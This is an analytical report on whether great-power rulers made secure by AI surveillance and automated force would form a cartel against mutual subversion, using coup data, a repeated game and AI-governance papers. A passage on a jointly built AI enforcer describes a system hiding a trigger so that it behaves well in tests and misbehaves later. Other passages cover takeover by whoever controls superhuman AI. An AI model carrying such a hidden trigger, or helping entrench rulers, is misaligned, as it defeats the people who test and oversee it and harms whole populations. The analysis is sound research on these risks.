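# Whether great powers whose rulers are entrenched by AI would form a cartel to protect one another

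## What the question means and how autocrats lose power today

An autocracy is a state whose ruler, or small ruling group, can stay in power without winning a fair election. Autocrats still lose power when colleagues oust them, crowds drive them out or, occasionally, a foreign army removes them. Artificial intelligence could protect them from most of these threats if it let a government watch everyone cheaply and replace soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders, with machines that do not. Suppose this happened in several of the world's strongest states at roughly the same time. Their rulers would have little to fear at home, but they might still fear one another, because each could fund a rival faction in another's capital or sabotage the computers used to control another's population. The question is whether they would then agree to protect one another's rule, much as firms in a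 cartel agree not to undercut each other's prices.

In this report, an entrenched ruler is a person or group that AI surveillance and automated force have made very hard to remove from within, though removal from outside may still be possible. Subversion means covert or deniable foreign action to weaken or remove a government from inside its own society, state or systems, so open invasion does not count. No great power has an entrenched ruler today, so all the evidence comes from less secure regimes, and applying it to entrenched rulers is partly guesswork.

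Writers on long-term risk usually discuss a more extreme case. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation focused on large global problems, has written about "stable totalitarianism", a totalitarian regime that lasts for centuries or millennia. Using what it calls a highly simplified calculation, it puts the chance of one over roughly the next century at below 1%. Rulers in a cartel would only need to expect to last for decades, and some regimes have lasted that long without AI. The Kim dynasty, for example, has held North Korea for more than 75 years. But a cartel would also need at least two such rulers in great powers at the same time, and the 80,000 Hours estimate does not cover that case.

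### Four strengths of collusion

Rulers could collude loosely or tightly, and evidence for a loose arrangement says little about a tight one.

The mildest arrangement is a non-interference pact, in which each side agrees, in writing or tacitly, to leave the other's domestic rule alone. Neither funds the other's exiles, broadcasts to its restive provinces or plants malware in its police network. This is easy to do because it requires only restraint. But subversion is deniable, and a ruler who finds foreign involvement in a plot may not be able to prove which state was responsible.

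Rulers can also trade favours. One might return a dissident who fled the other's country in exchange for face-recognition software or advice on censorship. Each trade can benefit both sides immediately, so it needs little trust, and two governments can keep trading while they undermine each other elsewhere. Such favours are therefore poor evidence of a broader agreement, especially since a state may sell cameras simply for the money.

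A guarantee is a promise of active help to keep another ruler in power. When that ruler is already close to losing power, the guarantor has to decide whether saving him is worth the troops or money. Powerful states can make such promises to small neighbours. It is much less clear that one great power could rescue the ruler of another, because the rescuers would have to help hold down such a large country.

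The tightest arrangement would be joint bodies that pool intelligence on plots, check for cheating and punish any member that breaks the deal. Strictly, only this arrangement counts as a cartel, which here means several great powers that hold to a pact or guarantee, watch for cheating and punish it. It would probably require each ruler to let foreigners near the apparatus that keeps him in power, which is a lot to ask when no court could enforce the terms.

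### How autocrats have fallen

How much any of this would help a ruler depends on what threatens him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik listed every authoritarian leader who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and then lost it by non-constitutional means. He left out natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions, because in those cases the leader may have gone willingly. He could unambiguously establish how 303 of the 316 leaders on his list lost power. Popular uprisings toppled 32 of them, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20. Foreign intervention removed 16, or about one in twenty. Regime insiders removed the remaining 205, or 68%.

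Svolik defines insiders as people from the leader's inner circle, the government or the security forces. Leonid Brezhnev was one when he replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Insiders still account for far more removals than any other cause when Svolik drops the leaders who lasted less than a year, so the result does not depend on weak new leaders.

The figure for foreign intervention probably understates the foreign part in these falls. Svolik counts any forced removal by an insider as a coup, so the 205 coups presumably include any that a foreign government encouraged or paid for. The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center is newer and larger, with 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, comprising 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Its researchers mark the cases in which a foreign government took part but do not try to identify which one.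 Even after the fact, the best records leave open which foreign government was behind a plot, which suggests that rulers would have trouble policing a non-interference pact.

How autocrats lose power has also changed since the Cold War. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Frantz extended Svolik's data to 2012 and found that military coups fell from almost half of autocrats' exits in the 1960s and 1970s to under 10% in the latest decade, while revolts rose from 4% to 12%. These percentages count every exit, including elections and deaths in office, so they aren't comparable with Svolik's 68%. Because revolts had become a bigger danger relative to regime insiders, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz expected autocrats to grow more suspicious of Western activity. Vladimir Putin had already blamed the West for the fall of Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, and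 Nicolás Maduro had blamed the United States for protests in Venezuela.

Coups still happen. In allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem Isn't Restricted*, John Joseph Chin, who leads the team behind another dataset, Colpus, counted 601 coup attempts between 1946 and October 2025, of which 299 succeeded. Ten of the successes came in Africa from 2020 onward. He counts far fewer successes than the Cline Center, presumably because the two teams define a coup differently.

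In early 2026, foreign force removed two autocrats in less than two months, a much higher rate than sixteen in 63 years. American troops captured Maduro in January, which Fortune (2026) ranked as the most assertive American action for regime change since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 28 February, the opening day of the Iran war, a US air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, DW reported.

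In both countries, however, the regime survived the loss of its leader. Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took his place, and shortly afterwards the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Maduro's Capture and Venezuela's Uncertain Future* described his regime as still seemingly in firm control of the country. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him from hiding. Four months later, security officials and experts described the new leadership to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) as younger, more hard-line and more firmly in place. Svolik's data cover leaders, and a ruling group may survive its leader's fall. In both cases, a far stronger state attacked openly instead of using subversion, and no great power could expect to do that to another without intolerable losses.

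### What AI could change

Surveillance here means the systematic collection and analysis of what people say and do, so that a government can find its opponents early and frighten off the rest. Until recently it required enormous numbers of people. Minxin Pei, a political scientist who studies China's security apparatus, credits the Communist Party's success in suppressing dissent more to millions of informers and spies, many of them unpaid, than to cameras or AI. People are also needed to read what informers send in. Valentin Weber writes in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025) that East Germany's secret police gathered more than its analysts could process, and he thinks AI has made such processing trivially easy. If software can read everything and rank it, a ruler needs fewer informers and fewer officers who know what the files contain.

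Automated force is police or military power that machines exercise, and it appeals to rulers because machines do not refuse orders as soldiers can. Svolik describes how such a refusal helped end a dictatorship in Romania in December 1989. Nicolae Ceaușescu's government summoned about 100,000 people to a rally in Bucharest, and the crowd turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and he was executed after a summary military trial. A drone fleet under his control would not have refused as the army did. But people would still have to build, supply and update such a fleet, and one of them might refuse, or a foreign intelligence service might hack its software.

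Intimidating the public and replacing the army's rank and file would do little, on its own, about the insiders who account for most of Svolik's cases. He distinguishes the problem of control, which is the conflict between the ruler and the masses, from the problem of power-sharing, which is the conflict between the ruler and his allies. Allies can hold a dictator to his bargains only by threatening to replace him. Svolik calls an autocracy contested when that threat is credible, and established when the leader has gathered so much power that it no longer is. He expects few leaders to reach that point. Those who do get there through a series of power grabs, each of which succeeds because the allies are unsure that a rebellion would work.

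Monitoring the elite would help the ruler in this contest. As Chin describes it, a coup requires plotters to coordinate many people while keeping the leader from finding out, and in a typical attempt much of the military stays neutral until it can see who is winning. Software that tracked the messages, movements and meetings of ministers and generals would make that secrecy harder to keep. It could also deter plots without catching anyone, since an officer who expects to be found out has good reason never to sound out a colleague. None of the datasets can test this, because no ruler in them had such a tool.

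Established autocrats do lose power, but seldom to their inner circle. Svolik's examples are Saddam Hussein, whom a foreign occupier removed, Muammar Qaddafi, who fell to a popular uprising, and Joseph Stalin, who died of a stroke. These categories can overlap, since NATO bombed Qaddafi's forces during the uprising. Some writers argue that AI would remove every old source of instability, including the ruler's death. A more modest approach is to take Svolik's counts of how autocrats lost power and exclude the ways that AI might prevent.

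| How the leader fell, 1946–2008 | Leaders | Share of all 303 | Share with insiders struck out | Share with insiders and the public struck out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders | 205 | 68% | – | – |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% | 33% | – |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% | 31% | – |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% | 20% | 56% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% | 16% | 44% |

The last two columns are simple arithmetic on Svolik's figures. The number of foreign interventions stays at sixteen throughout. Removing the other ways of losing power would not make a foreign attack more likely, and most of the leaders in the data ran states much weaker than a great power. But foreign intervention, which is last on today's list of threats to a ruler, would be close to the top of the shortened list. That makes the question of a cartel worth asking, though the counts don't show whether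 sixteen cases in 63 years would worry such a ruler enough to join one.

### What governments have deployed so far

China has gone furthest. Weber estimates that it has 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two citizens. For the past fifteen years it has mainly worked on connecting systems that different firms built for different cities. Two cross-provincial networks, around Beijing and Shanghai, together cover areas with about 283 million people, a fifth of the population. Police can use language models from the Chinese firm DeepSeek to search hundreds of thousands of cameras for, say, a person in a green hoodie.

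Some newer systems can act as well as monitor. In March 2025 the computer maker Lenovo introduced a city-management system in which one AI "superagent" directs others and can carry out decisions, where its predecessor only suggested them. Yichang and Wuyishan were the first two cities to adopt it. For now, people set the goals and approve the crucial decisions. Weber describes a hypothetical case in which police order such a system to make sure that a protest does not recur, and it bars everyone who took part from public transport and confines their cars to a fixed area. His account of the launch relies on Chinese press coverage, which is better evidence of what a city has bought than of how well it works.

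Automated force is further behind. In the same month, Hangzhou's police introduced a humanoid robot, Bin Xiaoxin, alongside drones, driverless cars and other robots on two and four legs. These machines are allowed to identify suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anyone, because the police want "digital assistants, not digital deciders". Weber, writing in October 2025, expects that to change, and the rules may have loosened since. But a force that cannot make arrests is far from one that could have kept Ceaușescu in power.

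The surveillance Weber describes mostly reaches the lower ranks of the elite. Cameras and sensors let the leadership in Beijing see the provinces without relying on reports that local officials could doctor, although information from Tibet still passes through layers of bureaucrats. The Party also keeps several rival security agencies so that each can check the others, much as it did before AI. These measures help the leadership against a provincial party secretary, but Svolik's figures suggest that the main threat to a ruler comes from people closer to him, in the politburo and the high command.

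The system has also missed things in plain sight. In November 2022 thousands of people in several cities protested against covid lockdowns after ten people died in a fire in Ürümqi. Two years later tens of thousands of students began cycling overnight from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, a harmless craze that officials watched on their screens for weeks and then hurriedly shut down when it clogged the highway. Weber's conclusion that no amount of surveillance can make a brittle regime resilient seems too strong, because neither episode came close to threatening the leadership, and he himself cites research which found that regimes relying on digital repression last longer. His examples do support the narrower claim that the Chinese state still depends on human judgement at every important step and that this judgement is often poor. China has built much of the surveillance that entrenchment would need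 but very little of the automated force.

### Entrenchment in a democracy

The definition of an entrenched ruler does not require the country to be an autocracy today. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems for surveillance and policing in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The systems included Flock Safety's licence-plate readers in the United States and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The researchers expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ sharply between types of regime, but found them in democracies and autocracies alike, in different mixtures: police use of data that agencies had gathered for administration, rules too loose to deter misuse, staff who ignored the human checks meant to restrain the software, and labels that single out vulnerable minorities.

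Six cases cannot show that any democracy is close to entrenchment, and the researchers chose these six partly because public documents about them existed in English. Sania and colleagues distinguish authoritarian practices from authoritarian regimes, and a country with plate readers and working courts has only the practices. The comparison does show that the tools already exist on both sides, so a government bent on staying in office would not have to start from nothing.

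People could also take power more abruptly, through AI itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the upheavals that very fast AI progress might bring, lists a takeover by whoever controls AI far more capable than humans. This danger comes from control of the technology, whatever a country's constitution, so the paper recommends keeping advanced AI available to many parties within countries as well as across them. 80,000 Hours thinks the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future is for a totalitarian actor to take over one of the most powerful countries and entrench itself there.

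A future cartel of great powers could therefore include the United States as easily as China or Russia. Today's quarrels between democracies and autocracies would then be a poor guide to how those states would treat one another, since a ruler who had ended free elections at home would have lost one of the usual reasons for wanting them abroad.

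## The case for a cartel: rulers who can unseat one another would agree not to

Two entrenched rulers might be safe from threats at home but still able to unseat each other by subversion. If both try, each faces a danger that neither would face if they left each other alone. A deal to stop would make both better off, provided that both care more about keeping power at home than about gaining influence abroad. An entrenched ruler may also expect to stay in office for decades, which would give him a long time to benefit from the deal and a good reason not to break it for a short-term gain.

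An agreement not to unseat one another would help rulers most if subversion is the main way one great power could remove another's ruler. The political scientist James Fearon gives a reason to think it is in his contribution to a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that great powers with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of valuable work, could still destroy one another with nuclear weapons. Even a state with a huge lead in wealth and conventional arms therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon expects more danger from small groups that use AGI to build weapons of mass destruction or run mass subversion. If he is right, a ruler who wanted to unseat another would have to do it by stealth, and both would want to keep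 the tools for subversion and mass destruction away from everyone else.

The assumption about what rulers want is shakier. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a paper on whether AGI could make institutions last for millions of years, mentions Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which ended after twelve years when Germany lost the Second World War. Hitler had crushed almost all organised opposition at home, but he lost power by trying to conquer his neighbours. A ruler with his priorities would not give up a chance to defeat a rival in exchange for safety, so the argument applies only to rulers more cautious than he was.

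### Why great powers already hold back

States have always interfered in one another's politics, but *Subversion* (Oxford University Press, 2025) points out that most of what researchers know about it comes from the Cold War and from big powers manipulating small ones. In *A Measure Short of War* (2025), the independent researcher Jill Kastner and the Dartmouth political scientist William Wohlforth trace subversion between great powers from ancient Greece to the present. They define it as any "hostile, unwanted action," open or covert, inside a rival's borders that aims to weaken its authority or change its policies. Governments like it because it is cheap and lets them hurt a rival without going to war. Yet great powers use it against their peers less than they could. According to Martial Fanga Agbor's review for Air University Press, Kastner and Wohlforth attribute this to fear of escalation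 and of damage to a state's reputation.

Wohlforth had worked out the theory earlier, in *Realism and great power subversion* (2020). He assumes that leaders weigh costs against benefits, and argues that this explains why great powers at peace subvert each other relatively little, why those at war do so much more, and why both treat weaker states more harshly. A peer at peace can retaliate or escalate, an enemy in wartime is already doing what harm it can, and a weak state can do little in return. Wohlforth illustrates the theory with short case studies of Soviet and American subversion in the mid-twentieth century, which he describes as preliminary support.

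If Wohlforth is right, great powers already hold back from interfering with one another without signing anything, so a tacit non-interference pact would be a small step. But rulers would also have less reason to form a cartel, since fear of escalation already prevents much of the interference. The same finding implies that this restraint would fail if two powers were fighting over a third country, because their rulers would then have much less reason to leave each other alone. All of these cases involve governments that could fall in the ordinary ways, so they can't show whether entrenched rulers would be more or less careful.

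Subversion is also hard to do well. Lennart Maschmeyer argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that anyone working secretly inside a rival's systems has to trade off speed, the size of the effect and control over it. Rushing a plot or trying to increase its effect makes discovery or unintended results more likely. A ruler who believed this would expect to gain less from cheating on a pact, but would also feel less need for one. AI might loosen the trade-off, for example by finding weaknesses in a rival's software faster, which would make both cheating and the pact more valuable.

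### What the members would have to do

In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler wrote that firms in a cartel have to agree on terms, notice when a member breaks them and make breaking them unprofitable. He thought the main threat to a cartel was secret price cutting, because once rivals know about a cut they can match it and the cheater gains nothing. Governments that invite sealed bids and then publish every bid therefore help colluding suppliers, who can see at once if one of them has undercut the rest.

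Rulers would struggle even to agree on terms. Funding an armed faction would clearly break a non-interference pact, but it is less clear whether sheltering an exile or broadcasting in a neighbour's minority language would. Spying would be even harder to cover. Few governments would promise to stop it, but a foreign service that breaks into a police network to read files may also be able to shut the network down, and the victim can't tell which it intends in time to respond.

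Rulers would find it harder than firms do to detect violations. A firm that cuts its price has to let customers know, and they may talk, but a well-run plot can be known only to the people in it. A ruler would also have to identify the government behind a plot in time to respond, and the Cline Center's researchers do not try to name the foreign government behind a coup even years later. If he believes that only one state has both the motive and the means, he has an obvious suspect, but each additional great power adds another. If Fearon is right about small groups, the culprit may not be a state at all.

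Punishment depends on identifying the culprit. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, writes that a government that expects its attack to stay secret is very hard to deter with threats of retaliation. He is discussing attacks on a rival's AI industry, but the same reasoning applies to plots against rulers. Attacks small enough to hide may not do much harm to a company with many data centres, but a plot that involves only a handful of officers can still remove a ruler.

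### The bargain as a repeated game

A simple game shows how these problems interact. The numbers are invented, so only the comparisons between them matter. In each round, two rulers each choose whether to subvert the other. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both subvert, each gets 1. If only one subverts, he gets 5 and his victim gets 0. In a single round, each does better by subverting, whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 4.

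This can change if the rulers face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose both hold back until one cheats, and then subvert each other in every later round. Each ruler gives the next round a weight w compared with this one, from 0 for a ruler who cares only about today to nearly 1 for a very patient one. Holding back is worth 4 + 4w + 4w² + …, or 4/(1 − w). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Holding back is therefore at least as good as cheating when w is at least (5 − 4)/(5 − 1), or 0.25.

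The required weight is low, and entrenchment should help rulers meet it. A ruler with a 30% chance of losing office before the next round can't sensibly give that round a weight above 0.7, while one with a 2% chance could go as high as 0.98. The required weight falls further if the ruler cares little about foreign gains. If cheating alone yields 4.2 instead of 5, it is only about 0.06. This is the strongest form of the case for collusion, because secure rulers are patient enough to keep a deal that insecure ones would break.

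If cheating is detected slowly, rulers must give the future much more weight for holding back to be the better choice. Suppose the victim takes four rounds to notice. The cheater gains 1 in each of those rounds and loses 3 in every round afterwards, so holding back is better only if w⁴ is at least 0.25, which requires a w of about 0.71 or more. If the victim never finds out who was responsible, cheating is better however patient the ruler is.

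Good defences also raise the required weight. Suppose rulers protect themselves so well that mutual subversion does little harm and is worth 3.5 a round. A cheater then has little to fear from retaliation, and the required weight rises to 1/1.5, or 0.67, even if the victim notices at once. With a four-round delay in detection as well, it is 0.90. However, strong defences would probably also make the cheater's own plots less effective. If they cut his reward from 5 to 4.2, the required weight with immediate detection drops to 0.29. The effect of better defences therefore depends largely on whether they make cheating less profitable or only make retaliation less painful.

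A ruler also can't retaliate once he has lost power. Suppose that subversion has probability q of removing the other ruler in the first round, and that his successor returns to restraint without retaliating. The required weight becomes 1/(4 − 3q), which is 0.40 if the chance of success is 50% and 0.77 if it is 90%. If success is certain, no pact can hold. Assuming a forgiving successor is generous to the cheater, though. Iran's regime outlived Khamenei and by some accounts became more hard-line, so a cheater would have to expect revenge from whoever came next.

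| What the game assumes | Lowest weight on the next round at which holding back pays |
|---|---|
| Basic payoffs, cheating noticed at once | 0.25 |
| Cheating alone pays 4.2 | 0.06 |
| Victim notices after four rounds | 0.71 |
| Mutual subversion pays 3.5 | 0.67 |
| Mutual subversion pays 3.5 and victim notices after four rounds | 0.90 |
| Mutual subversion pays 3.5 and cheating alone pays 4.2 | 0.29 |
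| Even chance that cheating removes the other ruler, whose successor forgives | 0.40 |

An entrenched ruler with a weight of 0.98 would meet the threshold in every row of the table. He would still be tempted to cheat by a plot that nobody could trace, or by one almost certain to bring down both the other ruler and the people who would avenge him.

Even when a pact would be stable in this game, endless subversion would be stable too, because a ruler who expects the other to cheat does best by cheating. Patience could help only after the rulers had come to trust each other. Permanent retaliation is dangerous when accusations can be wrong, since one false alarm ends the deal for good, but a milder punishment deters less. The payoffs in the game also stay the same in every round, whereas in reality they would change if one side's AI pulled far ahead.

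Mueller notes that a state can reassure its rivals by leaving itself open to punishment, and lists deliberately keeping American AI infrastructure vulnerable as one option. Rulers could in principle strengthen punishment in the same way, by leaving part of their security apparatus exposed so that each had something to lose. But Mueller also warns that a state cannot maximise both protection and reassurance, and it is hard to picture a ruler choosing reassurance when his own position is at risk.

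### Letting jointly built AI enforce the deal

Finnveden and colleagues think that reaching agreement with other powers would be a much larger obstacle to a lasting institution than the cost of running it. Part of the difficulty is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side can't credibly promise to keep it once it grows stronger. They suggest, speculatively, that rivals with serious disagreements could address this by settling on some compromise goals, designing AI systems together to pursue them, and giving those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce the compromise later.

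The enforcer would remain in place when a ruler was unseated, so it could punish a successful plot as well as a failed one. For a cartel of rulers, this would fill the biggest gap in the game. Mueller mentions a cruder version in a footnote, in which a state makes its threats credible by automating retaliation, as with the doomsday machine that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined. A ruler could set that up alone, but an enforcer that both sides had built might be less likely to act on one side's mistaken suspicion.

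Finnveden and colleagues also explain why rulers might want such an arrangement soon. If AI speeds up research and politics, a person could live through far more wars and shifts of power in a single year than people do now. Leaders who wanted only to keep power and stay safe during their own lifetimes might then have to make the world much more stable, possibly through central enforcement of international agreements. They could start with a version meant to last a few decades and extend it as they learned more. The paper covers what would be technically feasible, with little on who would choose to do it.

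Each side would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the shared system. Finnveden and colleagues propose testing it in many simulated crises and inspecting its internal computations. They admit that a system could behave well in tests but misbehave when it sees an input that is easy to recognise but that testers cannot produce, such as the two prime factors of an enormous number. This is the obvious way for rival rulers to cheat, because one side's engineers could hide such a trigger in the system and keep the factors to themselves. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the system closely whenever it meets such an input, and relying on inspection of its internals. They also concede that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people.

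Even a perfectly honest enforcer would worry a ruler, because one strong enough to punish the head of a great power is probably strong enough to remove him. Rulers might settle for something weaker, such as a shared system that examines evidence of a plot and reports only whether the other side was behind it. That would speed up detection, which matters a great deal in the game, and leave punishment to the rulers, but the system would still have to read some of each side's most sensitive files.

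### The "AI cartel" that would not protect rulers

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the RAND collection, also call for a cartel, but in theirs the leading states and companies would stop trying to limit AI itself and agree to keep military AI visibly distinct from the civilian kind. They argue that AI limits are hard to verify. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant and learn little about a country's other forces, but military and civilian AI are so alike and so widespread that checking compliance would expose a state's military and industrial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control. Members of the cartel might put verifiable digital marks in military systems, run them on separate hardware and networks, and audit one another. Outsiders would face stricter rules and would have to adopt the same standards to buy advanced military AI.

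None of this would keep anyone in office, since two members could mark every drone correctly and still finance coups against each other. But Vaynman and Volpe's conditions for such a group to last are still relevant. They say the incentive to cheat must stay low, meaning that a member can't keep a secret advantage for long or gain much from it in the meantime. The thresholds in the repeated game depend on the same two things, the delay before detection and the reward for cheating. These conditions look harder for rulers to meet, because a hidden weapons programme may take years to produce an advantage, while a well-prepared coup takes a night. Vaynman and Volpe's worry about inspection is also more serious here, because checking for plots would mean looking inside a rival's intelligence services.

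Vaynman and Volpe's best precedent for collusion between enemies is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War to stop other countries getting the bomb. They also cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose main members, including the United States, Russia and France, coordinated their exports and imposed harsher terms on outsiders such as India. These cases show that bitter rivals can run something like a cartel for decades. But the rivals were mostly restricting third countries, and neither superpower had to trust the other with its political survival.

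Vaynman and Volpe do find that Iran's activities were much harder to hide because it had already accepted safeguards when it began pursuing a weapons capability. A non-interference pact might help in a similar way if it gave each side the right to ask questions about suspicious money or visitors. Even rulers who expected some cheating might then find the pact worth signing.

### Putin's offer in 2020

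Vladimir Putin proposed part of such a bargain while president of Russia. On 25 September 2020 the Kremlin published his *Statement by H.E. Mr. Vladimir Putin, President of the Russian Federation* (2020), which offered the United States a programme of cooperation on information security. Putin warned of a large-scale confrontation in the digital field and asked for regular high-level talks and open lines of communication through channels such as the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. According to TASS (2020), he also proposed an agreement on preventing incidents in the information space, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. The clause closest to a cartel, as quoted by The Washington Times (2020), called for "exchanging guarantees of non-interference in each other's internal affairs and electoral processes". These guarantees were diplomatic assurances,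 so in the terms used here he was offering a non-interference pact, with no promise to help keep anyone in power.

The timing of Putin's proposal did not help him. Brown (2020), in *Putin Proposes Election Non-Interference Pact With U.S.*, reported that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read the statement in a video weeks before the American presidential election, when American intelligence officials were saying that Russia was again manipulating social media in favour of Donald Trump. VOA (2020) noted that US intelligence had briefed Congress that same week on Russian, Chinese and Iranian attempts to undermine the vote. According to BuzzFeed News' *The White House Said Russia Should Stop Its Ongoing Meddling First* (2020), a senior Trump administration official replied that a good starting point would be for Russia to stop its current meddling.

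A commentary carried by Johnson's Russia List said that the non-interference pledge had met with ridicule in Washington and repeated rebuffs from the White House. It nonetheless suggested that the United States consider accepting the pledge on its own after the election, while assuming that Russia's leaders would not keep it in good faith.

The offer shows that a ruler who feared foreign subversion could find a mutual promise appealing, although it may also have been propaganda timed for an awkward moment for Washington. The clauses these outlets quoted do not explain how either side would have checked on the other or what would have followed a violation. The naval model offers little help with checking, because both crews see a near collision between warships, while subversion is meant to keep the victim from knowing who did it.

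The United States and Russia could not have made the same promise not to interfere in each other's politics, either. An American president can restrain his intelligence agencies, but he has little control over the newspapers, charities and exiles whose work Moscow counts as interference, so Russia could always have claimed a breach. Two entrenched rulers would each command nearly everyone in their own country who might meddle in the other, so they could make a fuller promise than any democracy could.

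## The case that secure rulers would need no guarantee

The bargain in the previous section depends on rulers fearing threats from abroad. A ruler with nothing to fear would gain little from a promise to leave him alone, and he would not give up spying or let foreign inspectors near his security services to get one. Work on whether AI could make institutions permanent suggests that an entrenched ruler would be safe at home. Fearon's account of nuclear weapons suggests that he would also be safe from invasion. If both are right, rulers might never bother to form a cartel.

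### The threats that AI might remove

Finnveden and colleagues, in *AGI and Lock-in*, list four things that have brought governments down, without claiming that the list is complete: foreign intervention, ageing and death, social and technological change, and internal rebellion. They use the list to argue that the short lives of past states are weak evidence of how long a state run by AI could last.

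Finnveden and colleagues think a regime could rule out mutiny by handing its critical functions to AI systems that share its goals. Rebels could still defeat loyal forces, but not if the regime were strong enough compared with its people. To show how strong it could be, they consider assigning an AI of roughly human ability to watch each person around the clock. In 2022, renting computing power on the scale of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or almost $88,000 a year, which was more than the United States produced per head. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so ten years later the same watcher might cost about $300 to $15,000 a year. They also think a regime could probably manage with much less surveillance.

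A ruler's death threatens his regime because the next leader may want something different. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They suggest that AI could speed up medicine enough to end ageing, or that AI systems, which do not die, could go on pursuing the founder's goals. They also cite Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. But those dictators could also lose power to coups and revolts, so death would matter much more to an entrenched ruler. When he died, his machines would have to start obeying someone else, so even a ruler who needed no help himself might want other great powers to promise to recognise his heir.

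New technology can also change what people believe, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect such change to stop once people have invented all the major technologies. It might stop sooner if one coalition were so dominant that no invention could help a weak faction overtake it.

They answer the threat of foreign intervention with a different kind of argument. They point out that it would no longer matter if the world were highly unified, for instance under a world government, and their later argument about resisting outsiders assumes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. Neither argument applies to several rival great powers, none of which would be dominant.

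The answer on technological change would also be weaker for a ruler with rivals. A world government could ban any invention that threatened it, but a ruler with rivals would have to adopt any invention that made those rivals stronger. Finnveden and colleagues mention that Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Only the answers on rebellion and ageing would work just as well for each great power separately.

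### Nuclear weapons as protection against invasion

Fearon's chapter in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues fills part of this gap without a world government. He starts from strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy, and its population is less than half of South Korea's and 7% of America's. Before nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless another major power was committed to defending it. Now it can deter an invasion on its own, even though the United States has thousands more warheads.

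He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength usually decide the winner. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Kim Jong Un can bid very high, because he probably cares more about keeping power than anyone else cares about taking it from him. The same would be true of an entrenched ruler in a great power, who would also have many more warheads.

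AGI would undo this protection only if it let a state destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one surprise attack or stop almost everything the enemy launched. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A surprise attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same time. The operation would have thousands of steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could add decoys or, if AI made submarines easy to find at sea, move them to lakes such as Baikal. Hackers could probably disable a command system only temporarily, and its owner could disconnect it from outside networks. A missile shield would face warheads that change course unpredictably, and an enemy could smuggle bombs in.

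In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, the two researchers argue that even if an American first strike destroyed 95% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal, the surviving 5% could still do enormous damage to the United States, so most leaders would not take the risk.

Other writers expect AI to overcome these obstacles. According to a commentary in Lawfare, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that superintelligent AI could locate an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. The commentators are unsure and think arsenals might prove quite resistant. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes a stronger case against Fearon, based on speed. It argues that rivals have always had time to repair their deterrents, but AI that automated military research might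 put one country years or even centuries ahead before the others could respond. Most of Fearon's countermeasures take time to build, so his argument is weakest if one state suddenly pulls far ahead.

North Korea also supports Fearon less clearly than it first seems to. It did not test a nuclear weapon until 2006. Analysts at 38 North, a think tank that studies the country, believe that the United States held back from bombing its nuclear sites in 1994 because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul (Digi24, 2026). Kim has also accepted a guarantee that, on Fearon's account, he doesn't need. His 2024 pact with Russia includes mutual defence commitments, and China gives him crucial economic and diplomatic help, according to NDTV's *Why US Strikes On Iran Will Harden North Korea's Nuclear Resolve* (2026). That help has blunted the effect of sanctions, which nuclear weapons cannot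 do, so a ruler who is safe from invasion may still want allies.

A foreign power can also remove a ruler without invading, as the United States did when it killed Khamenei. North Korea has tried to deter such an attack. *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, by the defence analyst Bruce Bennett (2026), describes a 2022 law under which the country's nuclear weapons launch automatically as soon as its command system is in danger. If enemies believe North Korea would follow that law, killing Kim would be as dangerous for them as invading his country.

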